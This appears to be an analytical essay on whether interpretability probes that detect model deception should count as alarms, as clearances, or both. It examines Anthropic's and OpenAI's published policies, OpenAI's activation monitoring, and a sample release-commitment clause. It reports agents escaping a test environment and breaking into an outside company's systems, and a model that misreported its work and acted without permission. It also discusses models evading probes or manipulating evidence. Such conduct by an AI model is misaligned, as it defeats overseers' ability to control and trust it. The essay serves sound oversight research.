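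Passing ordinary behavioural tests may mean little when conditions change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The old tests may have been good at finding the failures they were designed to find, but their results gave little assurance about a new way of using a model.

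Engineers can design some systems so that a failure doesn't look like normal operation. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI uses to authorise and stop research jobs. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every request for a model's output is refused, so nobody can mistake the breakdown for permission. A probe has no such safeguard, so if it stops tracking deception after a model's training changes, it keeps producing low scores that look just like an honest model's.

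The developer can protect itself only by stating that the absence of an alarm doesn't count as evidence of honesty until separate tests have shown that it should. To say this, the developer has to distinguish alarms from clearances. Separate bars therefore expose the gap here, provided that the developer publishes both.

### Dismissing an alarm and keeping the reassurance

Suppose the probe fires a week before an important release. Management calls the probe experimental and releases the model anyway. Six months later, the probe doesn't fire on the next model, and management mentions in the announcement that internal probes found nothing wrong. The colleague would be right to call this selective use of the probe dishonest, and it also ruins good evidence.

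Take a probe that flags 94% of deceptive models and 3% of honest ones. With a prior of 5%, its silence lowers the probability of deception to 0.3%. Now suppose that management dismisses half of all alarms, right or wrong, and in those cases also announces that it has seen no credible sign of deception. A deceptive model gets this announcement if the probe misses it, which happens 6% of the time, or if management dismisses the alarm, which happens 47% of the time. An honest model gets it 98.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is:

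0.53 / 0.985 ≈ 0.54

The announcement therefore lowers the probability of deception only to 2.8%. If management dismissed every alarm, every model would get the same announcement, so it would be worthless as evidence. The probe works equally well in all these cases, and outsiders can't tell which one applies unless they know how the developer treats its alarms.

A developer that had published a lower bar for alarms couldn't plausibly call a probe too unproven to justify an investigation and then cite it for a clearance, which by its own rules needs more evidence. The jumpy probe described earlier is a legitimate exception, because its silence is reliable even though its alarms are not, but the developer should say so before it sees the result. Mukundan and colleagues recommend setting standards of evidence before testing where feasible, which would stop a developer from choosing whichever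 standard suits the result.

### What developers have promised

There seems to be no published promise by any developer to take a stated action if an interpretability method raises an alarm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, mentions interpretability once, among Anthropic's plans for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic intends to assess how its models tend to behave, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", but the policy doesn't tie any action to the interpretability results.

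The policy is more specific about clearances. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its heavily used AI systems won't carry out sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument would likely include evidence that the models aren't prone to deceive. For models that can automate research, Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence, including careful thought about whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

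Anthropic's promises to delay a model also depend on what competitors do. For example, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because the delay depends on lacking that argument, an alarm from a probe matters only if it weakens the argument. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

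Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it leaves the choice open. This is fair, since a commitment tied to one probe could be out of date within months. But this also lets Anthropic decide whether a probe counts after seeing its results.

Anthropic uses interpretability findings both as warnings and as reassurance, as it did in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It also published the control that weakened the reassurance, so readers could judge the claim. Publishing it was good practice, but the policy did not require Anthropic to act on either finding.

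OpenAI has come closer to acting on an interpretability alarm. Its firmest older promises concern what models can do. In its *Preparedness Framework*, it promises not to deploy a model that reaches a High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The monitoring system it described in August 2026 starts from a model's internal activity instead. Classifiers read the activations at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

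Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when either involves tools and models at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol. It also reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

This is roughly what the staff member in the running case wants. A weak signal starts an inquiry, investigators look at different evidence, and people who want to continue must show that the alarm is false. Pausing one research job is probably far less disruptive than withdrawing a model from the public, so the action threshold is low. But a classifier flag doesn't stop anything by itself, because the investigators must first find a likely violation. OpenAI also describes the rule as its "current implementation",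 which is weaker than a commitment.

The published results support the alarms much better than they would a clearance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the records through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, the monitoring flagged a model in less than 15 minutes after it had reached the live internet through a faulty network setting.

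These two breaches weren't a random sample, since OpenAI knew about the first when it expanded the monitoring, and the monitoring flagged the second. Even if they had been, catching both would show with 95% confidence only that the monitoring catches more than 22% of breaches. The results also concern the whole chain of checks and don't show how much the classifiers contributed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further, at least in writing. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and is still working on the framework.

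The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes two recommendations relevant to alarms. Developers should have live monitoring with high recall and alerts that can automatically pause a run. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Researchers can look for this recognition in activations as well as in text, so a developer could use such a threshold to commit itself to acting on an interpretability alarm. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a model.

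OpenAI had put some of this into practice by November. Raj reports that researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, and that monitoring systems can have a job stopped within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI also tests how reliably its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A clearance needs that kind of evidence, but the test OpenAI describes covers reasoning and actions, not activations.

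A developer can act on a warning without having promised to. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Users can understand both faults without knowing about activations. A promise would matter more if a probe gave the only warning and the release was otherwise ready.

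The colleague's accusation therefore doesn't quite fit these policies. She thinks developers use a low bar for alarms to hide a gap, but Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published a bar that an interpretability alarm must meet to affect a release. Outsiders can't tell whether a given alarm would count, which makes the selective dismissal described above easy.

### Three ways to write the promise

The developer in the running case could promise to meet one bar for both uses, two unrelated bars, or a shared minimum with extra requirements for each use.

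Suppose developers apply the quiet probe to 1,000 models, 50 of them deceptive, with the costs assumed earlier. The probe flags 15 of the deceptive models and about 10 of the honest ones. Under a single bar high enough for clearances, the probe fails, so nobody has to investigate the flagged models. Ignoring the 15 correct alarms costs 1,500, while investigating all the flagged models would have wasted only about 95. A single low bar is worse, because the probe then counts as good enough for clearances and the developers clear every unflagged model, including 35 deceptive ones, at a cost of 35,000. Refusing to clear any of them would have cost about 4,700.

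Two unrelated bars avoid both losses but allow the gap that worries the colleague. A developer might require that a probe flag at most 1% of ordinary replies before it can raise an alarm, and that it catch at least 95% of known deceptive replies before it can support a clearance. A program that flags replies at random would pass the first rule if it flagged 1% of them, and the second if it flagged 95%. The value of an alarm or a clearance depends on both error rates, so neither rate is enough as a bar by itself.

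Using likelihood ratios for both bars would fix that. But if separate teams validate the two uses on separate data, one team may find that the probe responds to role-play and the other may never hear about it. Both teams can then complete their documentation without anyone asking what the probe measures.

The third design makes everyone answer that question first. Before using the probe for either purpose, a developer must show that its output depends on the claimed property and not on any of the named confounds. The developer then needs further evidence for each use. If an alarm triggers a costly action, the probe needs a low false-positive rate. If the probe is used to clear a model, it must cover the relevant kinds of deception, and the developer needs evidence that a model can't easily hide from it.

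The next table compares the designs on the quiet probe and a probe that learned to detect role-play. It assumes the quiet probe meets the shared minimum and the role-play probe scores very well on data assembled the same way as its training data.

| | One high bar | One low bar | Two unrelated bars | Shared minimum and additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet probe fires | No duty to act | Investigate | Investigate | Investigate |
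| Quiet probe is silent | No clearance | Clear the model | No clearance | No clearance |
| Role-play probe fires | No duty to act | Investigate | Investigate | No duty to act |
| Role-play probe is silent | No clearance | Clear the model | Clear the model | No clearance |

Only the last column acts on the good alarm without relying on the probe that measures the wrong thing.

### A sample clause

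Such a promise could be short. The figures here are invented, and a real developer would base its own on the costs it faces.

> We call this tool a falsehood probe, and we claim only that it detects statements the model believes are false. We will not use its results to decide whether to delay release, or as evidence of honesty, until we have shown that it flags false statements more often than true ones with the same wording, and flags no more than 1% of honest replies containing sarcasm, role-play or quoted lies. Before testing starts, we will fix the threshold and show that the probe flags no more than 0.1% of the model's replies that reviewers have checked and found honest. If it then flags more than 20 of 10,000 test replies, we will delay release and investigate. We will end the delay only when a check that does not share the probe's known confounds has explained the flags. Twenty flags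 or fewer do not show that the model is honest. We will cite such a result as evidence of honesty only for kinds of falsehood and kinds of user on which the probe catches at least 95% of known cases, including cases from models trained to evade it. If we find that the probe fails the same-wording test or exceeds the 1% limit, we will withdraw every claim of honesty that relied on it.

Paragraph 2 is fairly easy to satisfy. If the quiet probe's error rates held on 50 pairs of identically worded statements, it would flag only the false statement in about 15 pairs and only the true one in at most one pair, a split that would almost never occur by chance. For each confound, 300 honest replies with no flags would give 95% confidence that the probe flags fewer than 1% of such replies. Lie detectors trained on crude contrasts might fail these tests, but validating a decent probe wouldn't take years.

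Lan and colleagues suggest two more checks that would fit here. Researchers can test whether the method still appears to work when there is nothing to find, by running it on a null baseline such as a model with random weights. They can also report the cases where the method failed.

Under paragraph 3, an honest model would set off about 10 flags in 10,000 replies. If the errors are independent, it would exceed 20 flags by chance about once in 600 tests. If the probe detects 30% of lies, a model that lies in 1% of its replies would set off about 40 flags, so the developer would almost certainly have to investigate. But a model that lies in one reply in 500 would set off about 16 and escape investigation roughly seven times in eight. This is why paragraph 4 begins by saying that a low count does not show honesty.

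The words "checked and found honest" in paragraph 3 prevent the developer from rejecting the probe for correctly flagging lies. If the developer measured false positives on unchecked replies, a model that lied often in ordinary use would set off many flags, and the developer could reject the probe as too noisy.

Paragraph 4 requires many test cases. To be 95% confident that the probe catches 95% of one kind of falsehood, the staff need 59 known cases and no misses. Four kinds of falsehood and two kinds of user make eight combinations, which require 472 cases. The probe in *Telling FIBS* comes close to this standard for the model organism that lied to business customers, but it flagged almost none of the same organism's denials to free users, so the developer couldn't cite a lack of flags as evidence about what the model tells free users.

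The requirement about evasion matters even if no model tries to evade the probe. A developer that retrains a model after every alarm until the probe stops firing may end up with a model whose lies the probe can't detect. In that case, the earlier alarms were useful, but the later lack of alarms is very weak evidence that the model has stopped lying.

The clause incorporates much of the objection. The objection's first premise is that a valid method measures what it claims to measure, and paragraphs 1 and 2 meet it by requiring the developer to state a claim and test it. They also meet the second premise, because the same test applies however the developer plans to use the output. Paragraph 5 also follows from these premises, since it requires a developer that dismisses an alarm because the probe doesn't measure falsehood to give up the reassurance it drew from the same probe. If the only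 fault is a high false-positive rate, the alarms fail under paragraph 3 but the clearances may still pass.

The third premise holds only in a weaker form: a method whose output is unrelated to its target supports neither use. The hedging probe shows why the weaker form is enough. It would fail paragraph 2 as a falsehood probe, but its makers could call it a hedging probe, show that it detects hedging, and separately show that hedging accompanies lies in models like the new one. They could then use its alarms while admitting that it detects a proxy for lying. The clause contradicts only the fourth premise, because paragraphs 3 and 4 require evidence about more than validity.

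A weak point of the clause is that the developer writes the list of confounds. It could leave out one it suspects, and no list will include a confound nobody has thought of. Mukundan and colleagues want independent assessment where an institution's incentives threaten credible review, and an outside assessor could add to the list. Anthropic's policy already provides, in some circumstances, for external reviewers with no financial interest in the company to comment publicly on its risk reports. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined the first version of that policy and asked for ways to hold developers accountable, particularly for false negatives, because an inaccurate assessment can lead to a model being deployed without adequate safeguards.

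Lan and colleagues note that the field has no standardised system for auditing interpretability experiments, so outside assessors would have little guidance at present. For example, two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour, and only a third study showed that both were partly right. Lan and colleagues also worry that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they advise against trusting an audit system until it has been tested and refined in practice. A developer that adopted the sample clause now would therefore be testing the clause as well as the probe.
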